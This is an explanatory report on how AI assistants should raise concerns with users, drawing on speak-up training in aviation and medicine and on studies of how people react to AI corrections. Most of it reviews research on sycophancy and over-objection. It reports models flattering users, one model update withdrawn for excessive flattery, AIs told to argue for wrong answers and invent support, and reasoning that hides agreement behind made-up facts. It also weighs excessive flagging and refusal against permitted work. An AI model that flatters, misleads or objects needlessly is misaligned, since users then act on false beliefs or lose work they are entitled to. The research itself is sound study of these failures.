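Under the two-challenge rule, someone who raises a concern and gets no adequate answer raises it again. If the second challenge also fails, a pilot may take the controls, and a nurse or junior doctor goes to someone more senior. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer care staff, describes a version for trainee anaesthetists that combines advocacy with inquiry. The trainee says what they see and why it worries them, then asks for the other person's view.

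Suppose a user at an accounting firm tells an assistant to email a valuation of Harlow, a client, to someone at Brightwater, another client. The file is marked confidential to Harlow. The user may have picked the wrong name from a list, or Brightwater may be buying Harlow and have permission to see the file. The assistant can't recall a sent email, so it should pause before sending this one.

| Step | What the assistant could write |
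|---|---|
| Probe | "Is Brightwater the right recipient for this file?" |
| Alert | "This valuation is confidential to Harlow, and Brightwater is a different client." |
| Challenge | "I can't recall this email, and it would show Brightwater Harlow's figures. I recommend not sending it." |
| Emergency | No equivalent that leaves the decision with the user |

The probe is a poor place to start because a user who picked the wrong name thinks it is right and will probably say yes. Going through the steps in turn could also take three interruptions. If each counts as 10, as a pause did in the earlier payment example, the total is 30, compared with 10 for one good message.

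People warn gently at first, partly to protect a relationship, but an assistant can state the fact and the consequence and ask its question in the first message: "This valuation is marked confidential to Harlow, but the address belongs to Brightwater. I can't recall the email once it's sent. Has Harlow agreed to share it?" This combines advocacy with inquiry without assuming that the user has made a mistake.

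If the user replies that Harlow's finance director approved it this morning, the assistant can send the file. If they reply "yes yes, just send it, I'm late", they haven't answered the question. Repeated objections put pressure on the user, but a second challenge is reasonable here because the harm would be serious and the user may not have taken in the first. It should be shorter and ask only whether Harlow has agreed. The two-challenge rule is useful for warnings that the user has ignored, but it doesn't justify arguing with a user who has understood the warning and disagrees.

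### Whether training people to speak up works

The evidence is mixed. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, found two studies in which trainee doctors spoke up more after training. Three others reported only that more participants felt able to speak up, which is weaker evidence because people may feel less able to do so in front of a surgeon than in a classroom.

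*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two experiments with anaesthetists that used simulated operations, where researchers can stage an error without endangering a patient. Each included a workshop on techniques for speaking up. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that participants spoke up better afterwards. Raemer and colleagues (2016) found no statistically significant change in a randomised experiment.

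The positive result has a weakness. Pian-Smith and colleagues had told participants that they would get chances to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores as a result. People who know that a test of speaking up is coming are more likely to look for something to challenge. The null result shows that teaching people a technique won't necessarily get them to use it. It doesn't prove that training is useless, since a study can miss a modest effect.

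In both experiments, participants were less likely to speak up to a nurse. Since a nurse usually has little power over an anaesthetist's career, fear of superiors can't fully explain the silence. The review suggests that participants didn't appreciate the nurse's role.

Training the listener may matter as much. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a 2022 study, argues that research has put too much responsibility on subordinates. In its simulations, an obstetrician made scripted errors to see how the team would respond. Doctors interviewed afterwards reflected on how approachable they were as leaders. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) analysed 412 incidents and found that when people engaged with a concern, the team regained an accurate picture of the situation, which made the incident less severe. These data don't come from an experiment, though, and it may be easier to listen when there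 is more time to recover.

Some failures of an assistant's warnings will therefore have to be fixed on the user's side. A firm could tell its staff what the assistant's serious warnings look like and ask them to answer the question before approving an action. "This is a safety issue" works in a hospital because everyone has learned what it means, but a user without that training may read it as one more routine caution.

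### How an assistant differs from a first officer

An assistant's warnings may be too mild because it is sycophantic. The results can look much like mitigated speech, as with the replies in *Pushback in a Haystack* that mixed corrections with praise. Encouraging the assistant to be brave would not address the cause, since it has no career to protect. The developer has to fix the problem through training or instructions.

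An assistant also usually knows less about the situation than a first officer, who can see the same gauges as the captain and has trained on the same aircraft. In the Harlow case, the assistant may have only a label and an address, and Harlow may have given its permission by phone. The escalation schemes tend to raise certainty and seriousness together, but an assistant should treat them separately. It can say definitely that the email can't be recalled while saying only that the recipient might be wrong.

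Stopping is also easier to justify in a cockpit than in most of an assistant's work. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a crash is a million times as bad as rejecting a takeoff at low speed. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a crash is more than one in a million, so a vague "that's not right" should be enough. An assistant that stopped whenever something seemed slightly odd would interrupt its user all day, mostly over things that could do little harm, so it needs a specific concern more often than a pilot does.

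The right way to warn can also depend on who else is present. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, staff found it especially hard to correct a colleague in front of patients. They often used questions or gestures instead, which didn't always work. An assistant may face a similar problem if the user gives the instruction in a thread that someone at Brightwater can read. A detailed warning there could reveal confidential information, so the assistant should send it to the user privately.

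The emergency step is the hardest to apply to an AI assistant. A first officer is qualified to fly the plane, and airlines decide in advance when one pilot may take over from the other. An assistant that sent the file to Harlow instead, or deleted it to keep it safe, would be making a decision that belongs to its principal.

The assistant can still decline to send the email and tell the user so. The user has less authority here than over their own meeting, because Harlow would bear the harm and has had no say. Declining is also much milder than taking the controls, since the user can still send the file without help. The firm could go further and require a partner's approval before any file marked confidential leaves the company. The assistant would then be following the firm's instructions when it passed the request to the partner, much as a nurse goes to someone more senior after a second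 challenge fails.

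## How people respond when an AI corrects them

Even a specific, well-timed warning can fail. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a packing list for two weeks in Sydney in July, with summer clothes only. The assistant writes the list and mentions that July is winter there. Four outcomes matter:

- Noticing: the user reads the sentence and sees that it contradicts them.
- Believing: they accept that Sydney will be cold.
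- Acting: they pack a coat.
- Returning: they ask the same assistant for help with the next trip.

Studies often merge believing a correction, acting on it and returning to the assistant into one outcome, but these can occur separately. A user warned to pack a coat for a winter trip may believe the assistant and still leave the coat at home because the suitcase is full, or pack it just in case without being convinced. They may also avoid the assistant afterwards because the correction made them feel stupid, even if it spared them two weeks in the cold. A developer who judged corrections only by whether users came back might give the highest score to an assistant that never warned them about the weather.

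### Four kinds of reply to a false statement

*Pushback in a Haystack* found that models often mix corrections with praise, and it also tested how such replies affect readers. The researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers, with 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Each participant pretended to be a student who had made a false statement and asked an AI for search terms and study resources.

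For each of five false statements, participants rated its accuracy on a five-point scale, read a reply that a model had really written, listed the reply's three best search terms, and rated the statement again. Listing search terms hid the purpose of the study and showed whether people had engaged with the reply.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of reply:

- Affirmation only, such as calling the statement insightful.
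- Affirmation followed by indirect pushback.
- Indirect pushback only, such as remarking that people increasingly see the claim as an oversimplification.
- Explicit refutation with no affirmation, such as "is false".

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered people's ratings of the false statements. The table shows how often participants rated a statement somewhat or very inaccurate after reading the reply.

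| Kind of reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Plain wording helped, but more than half of the ratings still didn't mark the statement as inaccurate. The researchers suspect that people overlook corrections in long replies. Replies to such requests averaged about 47 lines, with pushback in only two or three. However, the researchers excluded unusually long replies from the experiment and chose ones with the relevant wording in the first fifth. Some participants may therefore have seen the refutation and not believed it. To find out, researchers could ask participants afterwards whether the reply had disputed the statement.

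Part of the difference between the two rows may come from the amount of pushback rather than its directness. The explicit replies contained several refuting phrases, while the indirect ones had pushback in at most two lines, so readers of the explicit replies had more chances to notice the correction.

Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly significantly moved ratings in the right direction. Chinese speakers may be more used to indirect criticism, but they also reported more education than the other two groups and read about partly different topics. With 100 speakers of each language and four kinds of reply, each result rests on about 25 people, which is too few to justify a separate rule for correcting Chinese speakers.

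The participants also differed from most users. Many crowdworkers regularly evaluate AI replies and have a financial reason to pay attention, so they may notice more than a hurried student would. But a student with an exam the next day has a stronger reason to care whether the statement is true. The statements were technical, and for each one, at least one model had failed to challenge it even when asked directly whether it was true. People might more easily accept a correction about a simpler fact, such as that July is winter in Sydney.

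Because every statement in the experiment was false, a reply that made people doubt everything would have looked effective. The experiment also measured only belief, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on the correction or used the assistant again.

### Objections to right and wrong answers

It also matters whether people can tell good objections from bad ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI and answered them again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

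In the first four conversations, the AI agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Depending on the group, its answers in these conversations were all correct, all wrong or half correct. In the fifth, it always disagreed. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
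|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

In the last two rows, the AI always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a new error. Participants who never learned the correct answers trusted an AI that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times.

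Unsure participants were especially easy to mislead. In the first experiment, they were no more likely to switch answers when the AI was right about the fifth question than when it was wrong. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%.

People did better when they started out confident in their own answers. In the first two experiments, participants were very confident on the first question, before the AI had a track record. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. The gap was smaller in the third experiment, where people who didn't learn the correct answers switched 65% of the time if the AI was right and 59% if it was wrong, but it grew over the next few questions.

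These figures suggest that false alarms do more harm than wasting users' time. In the earlier calculation for ordinary users, the 97 suspicious instructions included 40 mistakes, 40 deliberate choices and 17 sound instructions. Suppose users dismiss the flags on their deliberate choices, but correct 84% of the mistakes and spoil 57% of the sound instructions. They would correct about 34 mistakes and spoil about 10 sound instructions. A short flag would probably mislead fewer people than an AI trying to win an argument, but an assistant still has to count these spoiled instructions when it decides whether to speak.

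Trust also depended on whether people could find out who was right. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the AI's advice in real life. When they had learned the correct answers, the ratings were 4.1 out of 7 for an AI that had been consistently right and 2.5 for one that had been consistently wrong. Without that feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could have been due to chance. So an assistant that raises false alarms will lose the trust of users who discover them, but other users may keep following its advice.

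### Whether people prefer an assistant that agrees

The best-known work on this question concerns personal conflicts, not factual errors. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined being someone a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI's reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds.

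In the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable AI gave average ratings 25% higher for being in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. Their average ratings were 10% lower for willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They were also 9% higher for the quality of the AI's replies and 13% higher for how likely they were to use it for similar questions.

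Cheng et al. (2026) published a later version of the work in *Science*. The Decoder reports that it covers three experiments with 2,405 participants, and that neither a neutral tone nor telling people the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgement.

The critical AI in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user said. Some of these users may have done nothing wrong. They would have had good reason to distrust an AI that condemned them anyway, just as a user would distrust an assistant that called every date wrong. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that flattery affects people's judgement than that people dislike warranted criticism.

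In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it was the most objective.

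Many people can therefore tell whether an assistant is pleasant to talk to or gives good advice, and some prefer the good advice. They might choose differently for a packing list, where few people care whether the assistant understands them. But people don't always recognise flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. People do notice strong flattery when researchers ask about it directly. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones.

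### An assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, point out problems in the user's reasoning, hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it, and stay respectful. Two others were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

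The researchers first tested the versions on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

Then 200 people each talked to one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 vs. 4.41) and trust (3.73 vs. 4.26). Making the model more sycophantic than the baseline didn't significantly improve its ratings, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with users so often.

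People changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions with either version. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. On a contested policy question, a drop in confidence could be a sensible response to a good counterargument.

In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from an AI assistant. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic version, but their final emails were not measurably better.

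These results don't show that people prefer an assistant that gets facts wrong. The policy questions had no agreed answer, and participants never saw how the versions performed on the factual test. The writing tasks, such as complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones, may also have been too easy for better feedback to matter. Neither study tested the situation where an accuracy-first assistant should be most valuable, when a user is about to act on a false belief.

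Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone in their experiment with imagined disputes, writing each reply in both a friendly and a machine-like style. The friendly style didn't change how far people thought they were in the right. But when replies were friendly, people's willingness to use the AI again seemed to depend less on whether it had agreed with them or criticized them. That result was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that an assistant can be warm without agreeing.

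None of these experiments followed people after they left the study, so they can't show whether people go on to avoid assistants that correct them. A user who is annoyed by a correction at first might be grateful for it a few days later.

### What this supports about wording

The advice to state an error plainly has the best support. The experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack* supports it for English and German speakers. The paper also cites guidelines for teaching materials, based on research with human readers, that recommend clear cues such as "This is incorrect". An assistant that is unsure can say so and still state the error plainly, as in "I think this date is wrong". "Some sources take a different view" is vaguer and gives the user less to act on.

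There is less direct evidence for putting the error first. The experiment didn't compare early corrections with late ones, since all the replies had the relevant wording near the start. The case rests mainly on the fact that people can't respond to a correction they haven't read, and on research into alerts and human feedback. Teachers and managers often use a "feedback sandwich", with criticism between two pieces of praise. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites studies from workplaces and schools that suggest this may not work. Parkes, Abercrombie and McCarty titled their 2013 paper *Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance*.

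Reasons seem to help people judge an objection. In one version of their experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare statement of which answer was correct. Among people who got no feedback on the first four questions, the AI's objections had these effects:

| Form of the objection | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reasons | 81% | 48% |
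| Bare statement | 25% | 32% |

People who heard the AI's reasons were better at telling right objections from wrong ones, but they were also more likely to accept wrong ones. Participants were told not to use outside sources, so they could judge an argument only by how convincing it sounded. A reason the user can check, such as a weather record, should give them some of the feedback that made people in the experiment more cautious, though the experiment didn't test this.

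The advice against combining a correction with praise is the least certain. English and German speakers didn't reliably change their minds when a reply praised the statement and then hinted at a problem. But those replies may have been unpersuasive because they only hinted, and the researchers had too few replies with both praise and an explicit refutation to test this. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people. That is only a correlation, and the AI was often arguing for something false. Even if flattery makes corrections more persuasive, it could make false alarms more persuasive too.

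An assistant can avoid most of this problem by not praising the mistaken claim. For the trip to Sydney, it could write, "July is midwinter in Sydney, with highs around 17°C, so summer clothes alone won't be warm enough. I've made the list you asked for and put some warmer items at the end." It shouldn't open with "Great plan! Light clothes are perfect for travelling." The correction is friendly enough without the praise, and the user can check the season in a few seconds. If part of the plan is good, the assistant can say so after the correction, as long as it makes clear which part it means.

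Research on human feedback may also be a poor guide to how much an AI needs to soften its objections. Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, without telling participants which they had. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, people switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50%. The AI's messages were about four times as long, so part of the gap may be because it seemed more knowledgeable. Unlike a junior colleague, who may have to work hard to be heard, an assistant may already be more persuasive than its evidence justifies, especially when the user is unsure.

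## Training assistants to disagree when they should

If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, training it on their ratings may make it agree too much. The developer can then train it to object, but if that training only rewards objections, the assistant will object too much.

### How ratings reward agreement

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

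1. The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices.
3. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher with the preference model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

A small bias in people's choices can grow in the third step. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false belief in 40% of its replies, and the preference model ranks an agreeing reply above a correcting one 60% of the time. If the assistant writes two replies and keeps the one with the higher score, both will agree in 16% of cases and only one will agree in 48%. The agreeing reply wins 60% of those mixed cases, so the assistant will agree about 45% of the time overall. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of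 selection, where choosing from more candidates increases the pressure to score well. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that RLHF amplifies sycophancy through the covariance between endorsing the user's beliefs and earning a high reward, meaning how much the two go together.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for this bias in a set of human preferences from Anthropic. They described each pair of replies with 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. All else equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. Matching those beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted their choices. But the preference model also rewarded truthful replies.

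*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preferences, including Anthropic's, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid, and found a weaker effect. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. If most of what users say is true, people who reward agreement are usually rewarding accuracy as well, but it is harmful if the model learns to agree whether or not the user is right.

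Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy on questions without correct answers increased with model size and with instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a model on example instructions and suitable replies, so it doesn't require anyone to compare replies.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases. So the models seem to have treated the user's claim as stronger evidence than it was, rather than adjusting their answers to an audience. Training on ratings could still have taught them to overweight the user's claims.

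### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a publicly released update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering "to the point of unreliability", according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

A developer that compares versions of an assistant mainly by asking which one people like can miss that a version gives in to wrong answers. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the version that best resisted wrong answers got lower ratings for satisfaction and trust than the baseline. People who rate a single reply also rarely find out whether its advice worked.

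Withdrawing an update that made a model flatter users restores the previous model but doesn't remove the incentive that produced the flattery. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that records both one such withdrawal and a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy. Such a reward needs careful design, because a model can avoid sycophancy entirely by disagreeing with everyone.

### Missed errors and false alarms

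A developer should judge training by both kinds of failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts contain an error, and training makes the assistant much readier to object:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 50 | 20 (40%) | 45 (90%) |
| Sound prompts flagged, out of 950 | 19 (2%) | About 143 (15%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 51% | 24% |

A test made up only of flawed prompts would show missed errors falling from 30 to 5, but not how often the assistant wrongly flags sound prompts. The test also needs a realistic share of flawed prompts. If half were flawed, 86% of the same assistant's flags would be right, which would overstate how reliable its flags are in ordinary use.

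The trained assistant catches 25 more errors but raises about 124 more false alarms. Even if users act on every correct flag, they will end up with more errors than before if they also accept more than about one in five of those extra false alarms (25 ÷ 124). That could easily happen, since the persuasive AI in experiments by Jones and colleagues often talked people out of correct answers.

A training reward can balance catching errors against raising false alarms. Suppose the assistant earns one point for flagging a real error and loses w points for a false alarm. If p is the chance that the prompt contains an error, flagging earns p − (1 − p)w points on average, so the assistant should flag only when p is greater than w/(1 + w). With no penalty, it should flag everything. With w = 3, it should flag only when it is more than 75% sure of an error, which might suit remarks on style. For a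 payment that nobody can reverse, w might be 0.1, and the assistant should flag when it is more than about 9% sure.

The penalty controls how readily the assistant objects, but it doesn't make the assistant better at telling flawed prompts from sound ones. To reduce both missed errors and false alarms, the assistant needs better knowledge or more careful checking.

### When the user disagrees with the flag

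If a user insists that 14 March 2029 is a Tuesday, the assistant can send the email as worded without agreeing that it is. It still has to decide how much the user's objection should change its view.

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of this problem, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, because neither has a reason to think the other made the mistake. Under Adam Elga's rule, your confidence after a disagreement should match how likely you thought it was, before working on the question, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed. For equals, that is one half. Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the original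 evidence. If the bill does come to $43 each, the friend who calculated correctly has better grounds for confidence than the one who made a mistake.

An assistant and a user are rarely equally likely to be right, but Elga's rule can allow for that. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the assistant is right 90% of the time, the user is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the assistant is right in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4), and only the user is right in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). After a disagreement, the assistant's confidence should fall from 90% to about 86% (0.36 / 0.42). If the user is right 95% of the time on that subject, it should fall to about 32%.

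When a user repeats an objection, the repetition adds almost no evidence because it comes from the same person, so the assistant should count the objection only once. If it treated each repetition as a new, independent opinion from the 60% user, it would change its mind at the sixth.

Kelly's point matters more for an assistant than for two friends at dinner, because an assistant can often recheck the evidence. It should also respond to new evidence. If the user points out that the meeting is in 2028, when 14 March is a Tuesday, the assistant should withdraw its warning.

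### What a bare challenge can do

A challenge that contains no evidence may still help by making the model check its work. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The wording was the same whether the model had been right or wrong, so it gave no clue to the answer.

The change in Qwen3-4B's accuracy depended on how long its reply could be. When it could write only 96 tokens before giving its final answer, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Because it had started with 66% of the questions right, it lost about 90 right answers per 1,000 questions and corrected about 147 wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

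Lee derives a rule from this. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, b the share of right answers the model abandons, and r the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy changes by (1 − a)r − ab, so a challenge raises accuracy when a is less than r/(r + b). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is about 76%. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, began above its threshold on a set of science questions, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although the drop could have been due to chance.

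If these rates carried over to flags, the trained assistant in the earlier example would gain a lot from checking again, because only 24% of its flags were right. Checking before it raises a flag would be better still, because the user wouldn't have to object first.

The models still gave in too easily. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had been at least 90% confident in. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but changed far fewer of its answers. A user who read only the first line would have been misled about its final answer. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference, but Lee tested this only with short replies.

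### Training with invented users

Wei and colleagues trained models on synthetic examples to correct this. They took claims whose truth was known, added an invented user with an opinion about each, and trained the model to give the right answer whatever the user thought. This stopped models from following users who endorsed plainly wrong sums. It worked best after the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't judge, since a model trained to reject a claim it knows nothing about may simply learn to reject what users tell it.

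Later work found that such training can have this effect anyway. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on three models with about seven billion parameters. The researchers measured accuracy when the prompt contained a user's error. They also retested the models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, this time with a user suggesting the right answer and adding "I am not sure".

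| Method | Accuracy when the user was wrong | Right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 4–9% | 61–75% |
| Training on synthetic examples | 20–24% | 27–47% |
| SMART, the researchers' own method | 43–50% | 65–80% |

Models trained on synthetic examples resisted more errors but rejected most of the correct suggestions. Beigi and colleagues don't report how many suggestions the models accepted without any intervention, so the training may not account for all the rejections. The user's "I am not sure" also gave the models a reason for caution.

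SMART generates many lines of reasoning, rewards the steps that make the model more certain of the right answer, and then trains the model on this reasoning. It did well at both resisting errors and accepting corrections, which suggests that a model can learn to do one without losing the other. However, the method needs questions with known answers, and the models tested are now old.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) proposed a more direct solution, which is to train a model both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. In one condition, a user challenged a right answer by suggesting a wrong one and asking, "Are you sure?" In the other, the model had given a wrong answer and received a note with evidence for the right one.

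The researchers then made pairs of better and worse replies and trained the models to prefer the better ones. One set taught them to keep a right answer under pressure, another taught them to change a wrong answer when given evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. The goal is for the model to give in to pressure less often and accept more corrections.

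| Type of question | Training | Change in giving in to pressure | Change in accepting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On claim-checking tasks, training the model only to resist pressure made it ignore evidence far more often. Training it both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence avoided most of that harm and worked very well for obscure facts, but on maths problems the model gave in to pressure more than before. Across four models and four datasets, the combined training failed to improve both behaviours together in 7 of 16 cases.

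After training meant to stop models from giving in, Qwen3-8B gave in more on all four datasets, even though it had given in the least before. Developers therefore have to test each model after training, because a method that fixed one model may not work on another.

Before training, all four models also accepted the evidence less often when the user presented it as their own view. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when it received a reference note, but 53.9% when the same text began with "I think". Models should accept a good argument even when the user doesn't present it as a quotation, though some caution is reasonable because a reference work is usually more reliable than a stranger.

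Every note supported the right answer, so a model that believed any note would have scored perfectly. Ma and colleagues therefore can't show whether their training would help with a user who cites a false source. To test that, researchers would need to add misleading notes and measure how often the model accepts them.

The trade-off also appears in newer and larger models. When Shapira and colleagues told frontier models not to be sycophantic, the drop in following the user was closely correlated with the drop in following trustworthy sources (0.87, where 1 is perfect). In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models respond less to reliable corrections.

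### Turning statements into questions

A developer can also change the prompt instead of the model. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten matching statements. For example, "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" became a plain assertion, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), along with negative versions and versions about "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and two of those models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

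The models showed almost no sycophancy when replying to questions but more when replying to statements, and it increased as the user sounded more certain. The researchers therefore told the models to restate any statement as a question and then answer it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling them to respond "without being sycophantic". It worked even better when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never received the original statement.

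Because the questions had no clear answers, the experiment didn't measure missed errors or false alarms. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that replies still need to be tested for factual accuracy. Rewriting also removes signs of the user's confidence, which is sometimes evidence, and the researchers warn that it could subtly change the meaning.

The method would need changes before it could catch most mistaken instructions. The prompt leaves questions unchanged, so "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" would keep its false premise. Turning a request to email the team about "Tuesday 14 March" into "Should I email the team?" wouldn't reveal that the day and date don't match. The assistant would have to pick out the factual claim and turn that into a question, such as "Is 14 March 2029 a Tuesday?" It would also need to keep the original instruction so that it still wrote the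 email.

### "Wait a minute"

Starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" is an even simpler intervention. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky proposed it in 2026, and *Pushback in a Haystack* tested it on 500 requests per model and language. The idea fits how the models reason. The word "wait" appeared in more than 95% of the written reasoning from the two Qwen models, which were among the most likely to challenge false statements, but in only 2.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

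The phrase reduced praise for false statements and prompted more objections. Translated versions worked too. Some of the objections were false alarms, so a developer should try the phrase on sound requests before using it everywhere, or add it only when a separate check has found something suspicious. Ordinary users often can't control how a reply begins, but they can ask the assistant to check the facts first.

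### Reasoning that hides agreement

"Wait a minute" is a way to get a model to think before it agrees. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps more generally. They gave six models about 3,000 questions that had right answers and a similar number that had none. A user suggested an answer, or mentioned that a Stanford professor had suggested it. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

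On questions with right answers, the suggestion was always wrong. The table shows how often the models adopted it after answering correctly without it.

| Model | User's suggestion: direct answer | User's suggestion: with reasoning | Professor's suggestion: direct answer | Professor's suggestion: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
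| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adopted wrong suggestions more often after reasoning. All six models are well out of date, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact rates.

Beigi and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped little or made things worse, even for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Different measures may explain part of the conflict, since Feng and colleagues counted how often a model adopted the suggested answer, while Beigi and colleagues counted how often it was right. A model can use reasoning to reject the user's wrong answer and still give another wrong one. Neither result shows whether reasoning causes false alarms, because the user was wrong in both tests.

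When reasoning did lead to agreement, it could make the agreement harder to detect. On factual questions, Feng and colleagues found that models contradicted themselves, made calculation errors or invented facts that supported the user's answer. On questions of opinion, models left out the drawbacks of what the user favoured. The reasoning was still about as long as usual, with similar sentence structure and tone, so a reader couldn't detect these flaws from the style.

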